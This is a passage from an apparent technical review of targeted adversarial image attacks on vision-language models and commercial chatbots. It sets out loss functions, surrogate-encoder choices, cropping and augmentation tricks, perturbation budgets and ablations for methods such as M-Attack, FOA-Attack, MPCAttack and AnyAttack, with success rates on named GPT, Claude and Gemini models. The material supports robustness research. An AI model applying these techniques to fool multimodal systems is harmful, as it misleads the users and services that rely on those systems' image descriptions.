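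On ViECap, the complete method did much better than image matching, with a published targeted rate of 98.4% compared with 76.6%. Xie and colleagues added the parts one at a time only on UniDiffuser, where mixing in text accounted for little of the improvement. Image matching had a targeted rate of 90.0% there. Mixed features raised it to 90.6%, updating the captions at every step raised it to 91.7%, and pushing away from the source raised it to 94.2%.

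Chain of Attack's published targeted rates on LLaVA-1.5 were 14.5% for the 7B model and 12.3% for the 13B model, but nearly all of this came from half points, and the implied share of full successes was still below 1%. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, later measured a targeted success rate of 0.1% for Chain of Attack on the 7B model, and no more than 0.3% on three other open models and four commercial ones.

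Li and colleagues' method, MPCAttack, starts with a target image and has a small vision-language model describe it. For the CLIP part of the objective, the target is 0.6 times the image's embedding plus 0.4 times the description's. The rest of the objective uses features from two other kinds of encoder, which take only images. When Li and colleagues varied the mixture, they found that some text improved transfer but too much hurt it, which they attribute to the loss of fine visual detail. The text adds no information from the attacker, since a model derives it from the target image. It may help by emphasising the picture's main subject over details such as background and lighting.

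### Naming a class

Text alone can work well when the victim is a classifier and the attacker knows its list of classes. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes UnivIntruder, which uses CLIP as its only surrogate to compute a single perturbation meant to make any image look like a named class, such as "hen". The attacker supplies the names of the target and the other classes, and a public collection of images that need not contain any of those classes.

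UnivIntruder doesn't try to bring the image as close as possible to the word "hen". For a source image x with label y, it measures how the perturbation moves the image's embedding, and compares this with the step from the text y to the text t:

sₜ = cos(E(x + δ) − E(x), G(t) − G(y)).

It computes the same score sᵢ for every other class i on the list, and minimises

−log[exp(sₜ) / (exp(sₜ) + Σ exp(sᵢ))].

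This loss is cross-entropy on a classifier built from words. Moving towards "hen" helps only if the image moves less towards "partridge" and the other alternatives. Xu and colleagues subtract the source embeddings to cancel quirks of the public images, such as a blue tint. Subtraction should also cancel much of the modality gap, because the constant difference between images and texts drops out when the loss compares a change in images with a change in texts.

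At a budget of 32/255, UnivIntruder's perturbation made ImageNet classifiers output the target class for 69.7% of images, averaged over seven families of networks. Three earlier targeted attacks reached at most 28.2% with the same CLIP surrogate. One of them reached 66.9% with a surrogate trained on ImageNet, so UnivIntruder did about as well without any of the classifiers' training data.

Removing parts of the method shows what makes the text target work. The figures are success rates on ImageNet classifiers.

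| Version | ResNet | VGG | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 77.6% | 65.8% | 63.5% |
| Without the other class names | 20.4% | 16.3% | 13.6% |
| Without subtracting the source embeddings | 66.8% | 45.1% | 48.7% |
| Without random image transformations | 2.4% | 0.4% | 6.5% |

Without the other class names, the attack only maximises similarity to the target, much like text matching in AttackVLM, and loses most of its success. The random transformations matter even more. They rotate, shift, rescale, flip and partly cover each perturbed image, so the perturbation cannot rely on details that only CLIP responds to in one exact position. AttackVLM's basic objectives lacked this step, so its simple search may partly explain why its text targets were weak.

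The class names don't need to be exact. When Xu and colleagues replaced names with paraphrases, such as "jet-powered aircraft" for "airplane", success rates fell by less than five percentage points.

The perturbation also affected commercial chatbots, which have no fixed class list. Xu and colleagues tested 100 photographs with "hen" as the target and a budget of 16/255. They report success rates of 80% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 64% on GPT-4 and 54% on GPT-4o, but these figures include answers that named both the hen and the original object. The models named only the hen for 52%, 34% and 16% of images respectively. In another 24% of cases, GPT-4o described the hen as an unnatural transparent layer, which Xu and colleagues counted as detection. The prompt asked for a concise classification, which suits an attack on a single object better than a request to describe a whole scene.

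Some targets are hard to put into words. Xu and colleagues compared class names with example photographs as targets for attacks on ResNet-50 classifiers. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the name worked at least as well as 16 photographs per class. For a classifier that recognised 83 celebrities, one photograph per person worked better than the name, and four gave a success rate above 90%. CLIP captures the general appearance of a hen well, but it often captures too little of how a particular person looks for their name to be a useful target.

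## What does a target image add?

A target image can guide an attack even if nobody labels or describes it. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed this on image classifiers. They took a source image x and a target image xₜ of a different class, and solved

minimise ‖φₖ(x + δ) − φₖ(xₜ)‖², with no pixel of δ larger than ε,

where φₖ(x) is the list of activations in layer k when the network processes x. Earlier attacks had worked on the network's output. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that this one needs a target image and a choice of layer, but no target label.

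In one test, Sabour and colleagues used 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, a budget of 10/255 and a layer of 4,096 activations near the output. The network gave the altered image the target image's class in 95% of cases and never gave it the source image's class, although the attack's objective doesn't include classes. On five other networks, the altered image got the target's class in 97% to 100% of cases.

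Perturbations closed 88% of the distance between source and target on average at the late layer, but only 34% at an early layer, where the activations still resembled those of the source. They also closed 88% at the late layer of an untrained network with random weights, so the weakness may come partly from how such networks are built.

Sabour and colleagues also compared their images with ones made by Szegedy and colleagues' label-guided attack. The network assigned the label-guided images to the wrong class, but their activations were unlike those of ordinary photographs in that class. The activations of the image-guided ones were among those of real photographs. In 71% of cases, the altered image and the target image had the same three nearest neighbours in the target's class. A label-guided attack can stop just past a class boundary, whereas an image-guided one continues until the activations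 resemble those of a particular picture. This difference matters more when a language model has to describe the altered image than when a classifier only has to pick a label.

However, image guidance did not make targeted attacks transfer reliably to other networks. Those networks misclassified 54% of the altered images, but usually not as the target's class.

### What a picture leaves open

The label "dog" covers every dog, and a caption mentions a few facts about one, but a photograph also specifies the breed, pose, background and lighting. Most encoders represent each region of the image separately, which gives an attack much more to match than a word or sentence does. However, the attacker can't mark which details matter, and a target image gives no more control over the wording of the answer than a caption's embedding does.

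Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, start from the stricter goal of making the victim model output an exact description. They call this intractable without access to the model, and replace the description with an image that matches it. They measure success by having a language model score how similar the victim's description of the perturbed image is to its description of the target image.

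They also gave each target image several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", to measure how much of its content appeared in GPT-4o's answers. The answers matched at least a quarter of the keywords for 82% of 100 images and at least half for 54%, but all of them for only 13%.

### From one vector to many crops

AttackVLM, the 2023 method that compared text and image targets, matched one vector for the whole perturbed image with one for the whole target image. In tests by Li, Zhao and colleagues, it succeeded on GPT-4o for only 2% of images. They found that perturbations from failed attacks were spread almost evenly over the image and had little recognisable structure. Victim models sometimes described the image as "blurry" or "abstract", which reflected the perturbation but not what it was meant to show. Such vague answers made up 6% to 76% of failures for three earlier methods,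 depending on the method and the victim model.

Their own method, M-Attack, cuts a random crop out of the perturbed image at every step, enlarges it to full size and compares it with the target image or a crop of it:

maximise (1/m) Σ cos(Eⱼ(crop of x + δ), Eⱼ(crop of xₜ)), summed over m surrogate encoders Eⱼ.

Each crop covers between half and all of the image. Every crop has to resemble the target on its own, so the attack can't rely on a faint pattern that works only when the encoder receives the whole image. Successive crops overlap, mostly near the centre, so the target's main features build up there.

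The three surrogates are CLIP encoders that divide the image into patches of different sizes. Encoders with small patches contribute fine detail, and those with large patches preserve the overall shape. With a budget of 16/255 and 300 steps, M-Attack succeeded for 95% of 100 images on GPT-4o, 78% on Gemini 2.0 and 29% on Claude 3.5. AnyAttack reached 42%, 48% and 23%. An attack counted as a success if the similarity was above 0.3. In a test with 1,000 images, M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 86.8% at that threshold and 61.4% at the threshold of 0.5 that later papers use.

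Most of the improvement came from cropping the source image. Without cropping, most attacks failed, even though the perturbed image ended up closer to the target in the surrogates' embedding space. Text matching had also produced a better score on the surrogate but worse transfer. Rotating or shifting the image, which also changes the part that the encoder sees, worked fairly well in place of cropping, but changing only the colours did not. Crops that covered only 10% to 40% of the image were too small, and success fell to 57% on GPT-4o and to zero on Claude 3.5.

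Using one surrogate instead of three lowered success by about 40%. The surrogates that mattered most differed between victims. Leaving out the CLIP encoder with the largest patches cut the success rate on Claude 3.5 from 26% to 3%, but on GPT-4o only from 95% to 91%. Leaving out the largest encoder cut the rate on GPT-4o to 66%. An attacker who doesn't know what encoder the victim uses therefore has good reason to include several.

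Models that reason at length before answering were no safer. M-Attack succeeded for 94% of images on OpenAI's o1. On Claude 3.7, it succeeded for 35% with extended thinking and 37% without it. Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest that such models reason only in text, after an encoder similar to the ordinary model's has processed the image.

### Matching patches as well

M-Attack still reduces each crop to a single vector. A vision transformer also produces a vector for every patch, or 196 vectors for a 224 by 224 pixel image with patches 16 pixels wide. FOA-Attack, introduced in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025), matches these local vectors as well as the global one.

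Many patches show the same sky or wall, so matching them one by one would add a lot of noise. The attack first sorts them into K groups of similar patches and represents each group by its average. It then has to decide which group in the perturbed image should imitate which group in the target image. For this it uses optimal transport, a method for moving goods from several origins to several destinations at the lowest total cost. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the group averages in the perturbed and target images, the problem is

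minimise Σ Pᵢⱼ · (1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)), where every row and every column of P adds up to 1/K.

Pᵢⱼ is the share of group i that the plan assigns to group j. Suppose the target image has two groups, a bus and a road. The perturbed image's first group has a similarity of 0.8 to the bus and 0.3 to the road, and its second has 0.6 and 0.5. If each group were matched to the target group it most resembles, both would be matched to the bus and neither to the road. The column sums rule this out, so the plan assigns the first group to the bus and the second to the road, and the attack moves the perturbed image towards both.

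M-Attack-v2 (2026) also uses random crops, but it averages the gradients of several crops at every step. A single crop gives an unreliable direction because the gradients from one step to the next can be almost unrelated. Averaging makes the direction steadier and preserves finer detail.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares all three methods with the same surrogates, budget and number of steps. M-Attack averaged 34.8% on six commercial models, FOA-Attack 39.7% and M-Attack-v2 53.7%. Matching patches added about five percentage points to M-Attack, and the changes in M-Attack-v2 added about nineteen.

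### Encoders with different training

Adding more CLIP encoders as surrogates doesn't remove weaknesses they all share. MPCAttack, published in March 2026, therefore adds two encoders that were trained differently. InternVL3-1B is a small vision-language model trained to answer questions about pictures. DINOv2 was trained on images without any text and is more sensitive to shapes and textures.

The attack scales each encoder's vector to length one and joins the vectors end to end. The cosine similarity between two joined vectors is the average of the encoders' separate similarities, so joining them adds no information by itself. It does change the loss, which now favours raising the average similarity to the target image and lowering the average similarity to the source image. Each encoder's influence therefore depends on the attack's progress across all the encoders together.

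Li, Xu and colleagues tested the two ideas separately by adding the extra encoders to the older methods. The figures are targeted success rates on four open models, measured with 1,000 images and a threshold of 0.5.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | GLM-4.1V-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 17.3% | 68.1% | 59.9% | 31.0% |
| M-Attack with extra encoders | 24.2% | 79.7% | 69.6% | 33.0% |
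| FOA-Attack | 20.0% | 72.3% | 63.8% | 38.3% |
| FOA-Attack with extra encoders | 32.7% | 84.3% | 72.9% | 42.4% |
| MPCAttack | 32.5% | 88.7% | 73.9% | 58.2% |

The extra encoders helped both older methods on every victim. InternVL3-8B is a larger relative of a surrogate, but the gains on LLaVA were nearly as large, so that relationship can't be the main reason the encoders helped. The effect of the joint loss is harder to assess. MPCAttack did much better than the extended FOA-Attack on GLM-4.1V, slightly better on two other models and no better on Qwen2.5-VL. It also mixes a generated caption into its target, so the difference doesn't come from the loss alone. Removing CLIP weakened the attack more than removing either of the other encoders, probably because many vision-language models have image encoders trained in the same way as CLIP.

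### Loosening the match

Optimal transport has a drawback when the source and target images have little in common. It must match the full weight of every group of source patches to groups in the target image, even if none of them are similar. If the source image shows a cat on a lawn and the target image shows a kitchen, the attack has to make the lawn resemble some part of the kitchen. It may then exploit a chance similarity that exists only in the surrogate model.

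IAU-FOA, which Jia and colleagues published in October 2026 as an extension of FOA-Attack, relaxes this rule. A group may send more or less than its share, but pays a penalty for doing so. The penalty is proportional to the group's similarity to its best match, divided by the average for all groups. Suppose three groups have best similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The average is 0.6, so with the standard penalty weight of 0.2, their penalties have weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The third group can deviate most easily, but it stays in the calculation. For each surrogate, the complete loss is

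(1 − cosine similarity of the global vectors) + 2 × (average cost of the matched groups).

At every step, the attack also makes five copies of the perturbed image, with brightness multiplied by 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. It randomly strengthens or weakens red, green and blue in each copy, then averages the gradients. This discourages perturbations that work only at one brightness. The attack also gives more weight to the surrogates whose similarity to the target has recently risen most.

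Jia and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and tested each version on 100 image pairs and six commercial models.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 85.5% |
| Equal weights for all surrogates | 80.0% |
| Strict transport instead of loosened | 81.2% |
| No patch matching | 69.2% |
| No brightness and colour changes | 67.5% |

Matching patches in some form added 16 percentage points, only about four of which came from loosening the match. On three of the models, Jia and colleagues also tried using the same penalty for every group. This did no better than strict transport (82.0% against 82.3%), so adjusting the penalty for similarity does seem to matter.

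The brightness and colour changes contributed the most, at 18 points. Much of that gain may come from using several varied copies of any kind, because Admix, an older method that also uses five copies, reached 81.8% when it replaced them. Li, Zhao and colleagues found colour changes ineffective, but they tested them as a replacement for cropping, whereas IAU-FOA adds them to its spatial changes.

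Jia and colleagues also prove that transport gives a better next step than matching every group equally with every other. The proof covers strict transport, not the loosened version. It assumes that each group has a true counterpart and that broadly the same changes help on the surrogate and the victim. Nobody can check the second assumption when the victim's parameters are secret.

### Results on current commercial models

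The main test used 1,000 source images, each with a target image drawn at random from MS-COCO. The attack ran for 300 steps on five surrogates (three CLIP encoders, InternVL3-1B and DINOv2) with a perturbation budget of 16/255. An attack succeeded if GPT-4o gave the victim model's descriptions of the perturbed image and the target image a similarity score of at least 0.5.

| Victim | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
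|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9% | 34.0% | 52.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 31.2% | 34.2% | 50.6% | 67.5% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5% | 35.0% | 45.4% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.9% | 29.6% | 38.3% | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5% | 47.4% | 63.0% | 62.1% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5% | 58.1% | 72.3% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Average | 34.8% | 39.7% | 53.7% | 58.9% | 75.0% |

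All the methods in this table had the same five surrogates, so the differences come from how each method used them. MPCAttack's advantage over M-Attack-v2 comes entirely from the two Gemini models, and the two attacks perform almost equally on the other four models. IAU-FOA improved most on the GPT models, where the earlier attacks had been weakest.

In August 2026, Jia and colleagues repeated the test on five newer models, again with 1,000 pairs each.

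| Victim | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% |

IAU-FOA's average success rate is about eight points lower on the newer models than on the older ones, but three of the five newer models are from the GPT family, which was already the hardest to attack. Success fell by roughly ten points between the older and newer GPT models and by about seven between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, but rose slightly on Gemini. Newer models aren't reliably harder to fool, and can be much easier. With the same surrogates and budget, MPCAttack reached only 8.2% on Claude 3.5 in Li, Xu and colleagues' tests, compared with 72.4% on Claude Opus 4.8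 in these tests.

The source image hardly affected the outcome. On the first six commercial models, the average CLIP similarity between the source and target images was 0.475 in successful attacks and 0.466 in failed ones. Sabour and colleagues concluded that an attacker can make a network confuse almost any image with any other. These results extend that conclusion, for most pairs, to models whose internals the attacker can't see.

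The choice of image pairs mattered more. The complete method scored 85.5% on the 100 pairs used in the removal tests but 75.0% on the full 1,000. M-Attack-v2 and MPCAttack also scored about ten points higher on the 100 pairs, so that sample was probably easier. Each part's contribution could therefore differ somewhat on the full set.

The test conditions were also narrow. All source images measured 224 by 224 pixels, far smaller than an ordinary photograph, and the only prompt was "Describe this image, no longer than 25 words". A success rate for captions doesn't show whether the victim would also answer a specific question as if it had been given the target image.

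Nobody checked whether people notice the perturbations. Jia and colleagues report image quality for only three examples, whose structural similarity to the source images averaged 0.769, where 1 means identical. The other attacks shown scored worse, but a perturbation budget of 16/255 can still leave visible texture on smooth areas such as sky.

### Changing one detail

The judge was told to compare the main subjects and ignore fine details. A score between 0.5 and 0.7 means "same subject but different perspectives or missing details". If the target image shows a child eating cake at a party, "a child sitting at a table" could therefore count as a success. This scoring suits an attacker who wants to replace the whole content of an image, but it gives little information about attacks meant to change a single object and keep everything else.

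Replace-then-Perturb, the 2024 method that turns an apple into a baseball, handles this by using an edited copy of the source as its target. But if the object is small, replacing it may barely change the global vector. The source image then scores almost perfectly before the attack begins, and the loss provides little information about the region containing the object. Patch vectors would show the difference more clearly, because most would already match and only the few covering the apple would differ.

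*InstructTA* (2023) guides the attack with a question as well as a target image. The attacker chooses a desired answer, uses an image generator to turn it into a target image, and uses a language model to guess what question would lead to that answer. Some vision-language models extract different features from an image depending on the question. The attack matches these question-dependent features, so for "what colour is the car?" it concentrates on the car's colour more than on the street behind it. It also uses many rephrasings of the guessed question, since the real user may word it differently. The attacker needs to know which image encoder the victim uses, which makes this a gray-box attack and a weaker threat to commercial models than the transfer attacks above.

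The Intermediate Projector Guided Attack (2025) works on the module that links the image encoder to the language model. In models such as BLIP-2, this module is a small network called a Q-Former, which condenses the encoder's output into a short list of vectors for the language model. Different vectors can capture different parts of the scene. The attack moves them towards the target image's vectors, and an additional term keeps the content that should stay the same close to the source. This gives finer control than matching a single global vector. But Jia and colleagues note that other models, including LLaVA, use a simpler link with no Q-Former, so an attack computed on a Q-Former has to transfer to a different kind of link as well as to a different encoder.

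## Can a targeted attack be trained without labels?

AnyAttack is a targeted attack trained on images without labels. Zhang and colleagues trained its noise generator once, so a new target takes a single pass through the generator instead of hundreds of optimisation steps.

### One training step

AnyAttack uses two networks. The first is a CLIP image encoder, which turns a picture into 512 numbers and stays frozen (training doesn't change it). The second is a decoder, which is trained to turn those numbers into a noise pattern the size of a picture, within a budget of 16/255.

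Suppose a batch contains three pictures, of a bus, a dog and a cake. One training step works like this:

1. The encoder embeds the pictures as z₁, z₂ and z₃, each scaled to length one.
2. The decoder turns each embedding into noise, which gives a bus noise, a dog noise and a cake noise.
3. A shuffle assigns each noise to another picture. For example, the bus noise goes onto the dog picture, the dog noise onto the cake picture and the cake noise onto the bus picture.
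4. The encoder embeds the altered pictures as a₁, a₂ and a₃, where a₁ belongs to the picture with the bus noise.
5. The loss compares the two sets of embeddings, and its gradient passes back through the encoder to adjust the decoder.

For a batch of n pictures, the loss is

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log[exp(zᵢ · aᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ · aⱼ / τ)].

The product zᵢ · aⱼ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of original picture i and the picture carrying noise j. For the bus, the numerator is large if the picture with the bus noise has an embedding close to the bus's. The denominator adds up the same quantity for all three altered pictures. The fraction can be read as the probability of correctly choosing which altered picture is meant to be the bus. The loss is the cross-entropy of that choice, averaged over the bus, the dog and the cake. Researchers call such a loss contrastive because it compares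 the right match with wrong ones.

Suppose the bus's embedding has a similarity of 0.5 to the picture with the bus noise, 0.1 to the one with the dog noise and 0.4 to the one with the cake noise. The last figure is high because the cake noise is on the bus picture. If τ is 1, the three terms are 1.65, 1.11 and 1.49, so the fraction is 0.39 and the bus contributes a loss of 0.95. The decoder can reduce this loss by making the bus noise look more like a bus to the encoder, or by making the cake noise hide the bus. It therefore learns to produce noise that both adds the target and covers up the source.

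The temperature τ sets how strongly training focuses on the closest wrong matches. At a temperature of 1, the gradient pushes the cake-noise picture away from the bus 1.3 times as hard as it pushes the dog-noise picture. At 0.07, the ratio is 73, so nearly all of the push is on the closest wrong match. Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.07 over the first 10,000 steps, using τ = 0.07^(t/10,000) at step t. The decoder therefore started with an easier task and moved on to finer distinctions.

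They also repeated the shuffle five times in every step, which put each noise pattern on five different pictures. The decoder had to produce noise that worked on all five, but it needed to run only once per target.

### Fine-tuning and extra encoders

After this pre-training, Zhang and colleagues trained the decoder for another 20 passes through a smaller dataset, such as MS-COCO. The pictures that carried the noise now came from a separate collection. They tried two losses. The cosine loss raises the similarity between each altered picture and its target. The two-way loss applies the contrastive loss in both directions, so it also involves finding the original picture that best matches a given altered one.

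Some versions added two auxiliary encoders as surrogates during fine-tuning, to keep the noise from depending too much on one CLIP model. The decoder's own loss still used no labels, but both encoders were vision transformers trained on ImageNet, probably with its class labels.

Each stage helped in a test where CLIP models matched altered pictures with captions. Zhang and colleagues trained one decoder from scratch on the smaller dataset, and it did much worse than one with pre-training. On one CLIP model, the average retrieval score was 22.6% with the cosine loss and 26.2% with the two-way loss. Adding auxiliary encoders raised these scores to 25.8% and 35.9%, respectively.

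### The cost of training

Pre-training took 520,000 steps on three GPUs, with 600 images per GPU at each step. That is about 936 million image presentations, more than two passes through the 400 million images of LAION-400M. With five shuffles per step, the encoder also had to process about 4.7 billion altered pictures.

An attacker who downloads the finished decoder can skip this training. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) puts the computation for one AnyAttack image at 0.013 trillion operations. MPCAttack, which optimises each image over 300 steps, needed 56 trillion, or about 4,300 times as much.

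Because the noise doesn't depend on the source image, the attacker can compute the bus noise once and add it to any number of pictures. The target must still be an image. *VisInject*, a 2026 study that used the public weights without retraining, points out that AnyAttack has no mechanism for making a model output a particular phrase.

### The original results

Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 target images per task and added the noise to ImageNet photographs. In the retrieval test, the best version of AnyAttack made a CLIP model rank a caption of the target first for 14.8% of images and among the top ten for 48.0%. The best older attack reached 6.8% and 27.8%, and AttackVLM scored below 2% on both measures.

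The classification test used SNLI-VE, a dataset for testing whether a model can judge if a picture supports a sentence. The victim model was given a picture altered by AnyAttack and a sentence about the target. It gave the answer that fitted the target in 44.8% of cases, compared with 24.8% for the best older attack. Without the auxiliary encoders, AnyAttack's success rate fell to 17.5%.

The captioning results were weaker. Zhang and colleagues used several measures of word overlap to compare the victim models' captions with human captions of the target images. On CIDEr, one of these measures, AnyAttack scored 20.3 on InstructBLIP and 5.3 on MiniGPT-4, while the best older attack scored 11.8 and 2.8. Good captioning models score above 100 on unaltered MS-COCO pictures, so most captions were still far from describing the target.

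To test AnyAttack on commercial models, Zhang and colleagues took 100 target images and asked each model whether a text was "highly relevant", "partially relevant" or "not relevant" to the altered picture. Either of the first two answers counted as a success. AnyAttack succeeded on 31% of images with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 38% with GPT-4o mini, compared with 5% and 28% for the best older attack.

### Much lower figures in later tests

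Other groups have since reported almost no targeted success. In March 2026, Li, Xu and colleagues measured an average targeted success rate of 0.6% on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0. The noise made the descriptions stop matching the source image in 18.9% of cases, so it disrupted answers more often than it steered them. In October, Jia and colleagues also found an average of 0.6%, on six newer commercial models. Both groups used the similarity threshold of 0.5 described earlier. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports 5% to 6% on three commercial models, using a threshold of 0.3.

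But Li, Zhao and colleagues had measured a higher figure, 42%, on GPT-4o in 2025, also with a threshold of 0.3. The DarkLLM study by Sun and colleagues, which appeared in May 2026, tested four sets of AnyAttack weights and found large differences between them. Each set is named after its fine-tuning dataset and loss, with "bi" for the two-way loss and "cos" for the cosine loss.

| AnyAttack as tested by | Success on GPT-4o | Average similarity to the target |
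|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, coco-bi weights | 60% | 0.22 |
| Sun and colleagues, flickr-bi weights | 40% | 0.16 |
| Sun and colleagues, flickr-cos weights | 29% | 0.14 |
| Sun and colleagues, coco-cos weights | 7% | 0.04 |
| Lu and colleagues | 6.1% | 0.04 |
| Li, Xu and colleagues | 0.8% | 0.03 |

The choice of victim model explains little of this, since every row is for GPT-4o. The strongest weights, coco-bi, also worked on newer models, succeeding on 53% of images with GPT-5 mini and 46% with Gemini 3 Flash.

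The choice of weights probably explains much more. The last three rows have nearly the same average similarity, which doesn't depend on where a study sets its threshold. Lu and colleagues and Li, Xu and colleagues may therefore have tested the coco-cos weights or a version that was no better. This is only an inference, because the studies used different images and judges. Li, Xu and colleagues say they ran AnyAttack in its original settings, which could mean several versions. Jia and colleagues say they gave the older attacks the same surrogates and number of iterations as their own attack. It is unclear how this applies to AnyAttack, whose decoder has already learned from its surrogates and uses no iterations during an attack.

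The measured success rate also depends on the success criterion. Zhang and colleagues used a cosine version with auxiliary encoders for their own commercial tests. If this version resembles the coco-cos weights, most of the gap between their 38% and the later 7% comes from the question they used to test success. Their prompt included the target text, so a faint trace of the target in the image could be enough for an answer of "partially relevant". When the victim has to describe the image without seeing that text, its description must include the target for the attack to succeed. Even so, AttackVLM scored only 0% to 2% on Zhang and colleagues' question, so not every attack could pass it.

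Even the coco-bi weights would do much worse under a strict threshold of 0.5. If the 60% of answers counted as successful had all scored 0.5 or more, the average similarity would have been at least 0.30, but it was 0.22. Sun and colleagues must therefore have used a lower threshold, presumably the common one of 0.3. In that case, the successful answers contribute at least 0.18 to the average, which leaves at most 0.04. Any answer that reached 0.5 scored at least 0.2 above that threshold, so at most about a fifth of all answers (0.04 / 0.2) can have done so.

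The 0.6% figures thus seem too low for the best version of AnyAttack, while the original 31% and 38% overstate how often a victim model would describe the target. AnyAttack and the DarkLLM study share two authors, so an independent test of all four sets of weights would be useful.

### The price of ignoring the source

A perturbation that works on every picture is harder to find than one that works on a single picture. For a given target, the best shared perturbation can't give a lower average loss across many sources than using the best perturbation for each source. A perturbation for a single picture can build on features already in it. Lu and colleagues show an example in which FOA-Attack made a model see a cat by using shadows in the source image. The same perturbation failed on another picture without those shadows.

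Shahgir and colleagues trained a generator called SPARK that receives both the source and the target. It refines its noise by running the same network several times. On six open models, with a threshold of 0.5, it succeeded on 42.2% of images after one pass and 53.4% after four. AnyAttack succeeded on 0.4% in the same test.

Seeing the source accounts for only part of this difference. SPARK was also trained with three surrogates and a loss that also matches patches and intermediate layers. With a contrastive loss like MPCAttack's, its success after four passes fell to 41.6%, so the richer loss accounts for only about 12 points. The version of AnyAttack may matter more, given how much the four sets of weights differed. SPARK's success after four passes also depended on its training data. It fell to 40.8% on ImageNet classes absent from that data and to 19.9% on ObjectNet, a different collection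 of photographs.

The DarkLLM study gives a better idea of how much an attack loses by ignoring the source image, because it includes strong attacks with and without access to it. M-Attack, which fits its noise to each source image, succeeded on 86% of images with GPT-4o and 69% with Gemini 3 Flash. Two attacks that don't receive the source did worse. AnyAttack's coco-bi weights reached 60% and 46%, and Sun and colleagues' own generator reached 68% and 61%. Ignoring the source therefore seems to lower the success rate by roughly 10 to 25 percentage points, although these attacks also use different surrogates. With only one small CLIP surrogate, M-Attack reached 43% on GPT-4o, less than the coco-bi weights.

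A generator can also supply the starting point for an ordinary attack. After 300 steps, MPCAttack succeeded on 59.9% of images when it started from SPARK's noise and 48.5% when it started from random noise. Shahgir and colleagues also tested SPARK's noise as the starting point for a stronger attack with five surrogates, against GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. It raised the average success rate from 48.8% to 53.2%. The resulting noise can't be reused on other images, because the extra steps fit it to one source image.

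### One perturbation per target

TarVRoM-Attack, which Lu and colleagues introduced in January 2026, produces reusable noise without training a decoder. It takes one target image and 20 source images, and optimises a single perturbation on all of them:

minimise the average of d(Eᵢ(xⱼ + δ), Eᵢ(xₜ)) over all sources xⱼ and surrogate encoders Eᵢ, with no pixel of δ larger than ε.

Ordinary attacks with random crops become unstable in this setting, because the source image, its crop and the target's crop all change at random from step to step. TarVRoM-Attack compares each source with three random crops of the target and a fourth view centred on the point where the encoder's attention is highest. Like FOA-Attack, it also matches groups of patches, but it gives more weight to groups that already resemble part of the target. It starts from a noise pattern learned on many targets, which needs less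 adjustment than a blank one.

Lu and colleagues tested 100 targets, each on the 20 sources used for optimisation and on 30 unseen ones. They compared TarVRoM-Attack with FOA-Attack and with a simpler shared perturbation based on FOA-Attack. To test FOA-Attack on the unseen sources, they added noise fitted to the 20 optimisation sources. The table gives success rates on seen and unseen sources at a threshold of 0.3.

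| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOA-Attack | 93.0 / 3.3% | 85.4 / 3.1% | 18.0 / 2.6% |
| AnyAttack | 6.2 / 6.1% | 6.4 / 6.4% | 5.0 / 5.3% |
| Simpler shared perturbation | 66.7 / 38.0% | 61.3 / 36.8% | 13.8 / 8.7% |
| TarVRoM-Attack | 85.5 / 61.7% | 75.5 / 56.7% | 25.0 / 15.9% |

FOA-Attack's noise was almost useless on unseen images. AnyAttack did equally well on seen and unseen images, as expected, because its decoder never receives the source image. On unseen images, TarVRoM-Attack gained 24 percentage points over the simpler method with GPT-4o, 20 with Gemini and 7 with Claude. Its lead over AnyAttack is less certain, because AnyAttack's coco-bi weights reached 60% on GPT-4o in the DarkLLM study. TarVRoM-Attack's average similarity on unseen images was only 0.27 on GPT-4o, so at most 45% of the answers can have reached 0.5.

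Training on more source images made the perturbation more successful on unseen images. With two sources, it succeeded on 95% of seen images and 9% of unseen ones on GPT-4o. Success on unseen images rose to 27% with five sources, 42% with ten and 62% with twenty, while success on seen images fell to 86%. A perturbation that has to fit more images can't rely on the details of any one of them. Success on unseen images was still rising at twenty sources, so adding more might help further.

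The learned starting pattern helped most when optimisation was short. After 50 rounds, success on unseen images was 54.7% with the pattern and 25.0% without it. After 300 rounds, the figures were 61.7% and 52.0%. The published algorithm trains the pattern on the same pool of targets that the attack later uses, which could inflate these results, but Lu and colleagues report that the pattern also works for new targets.

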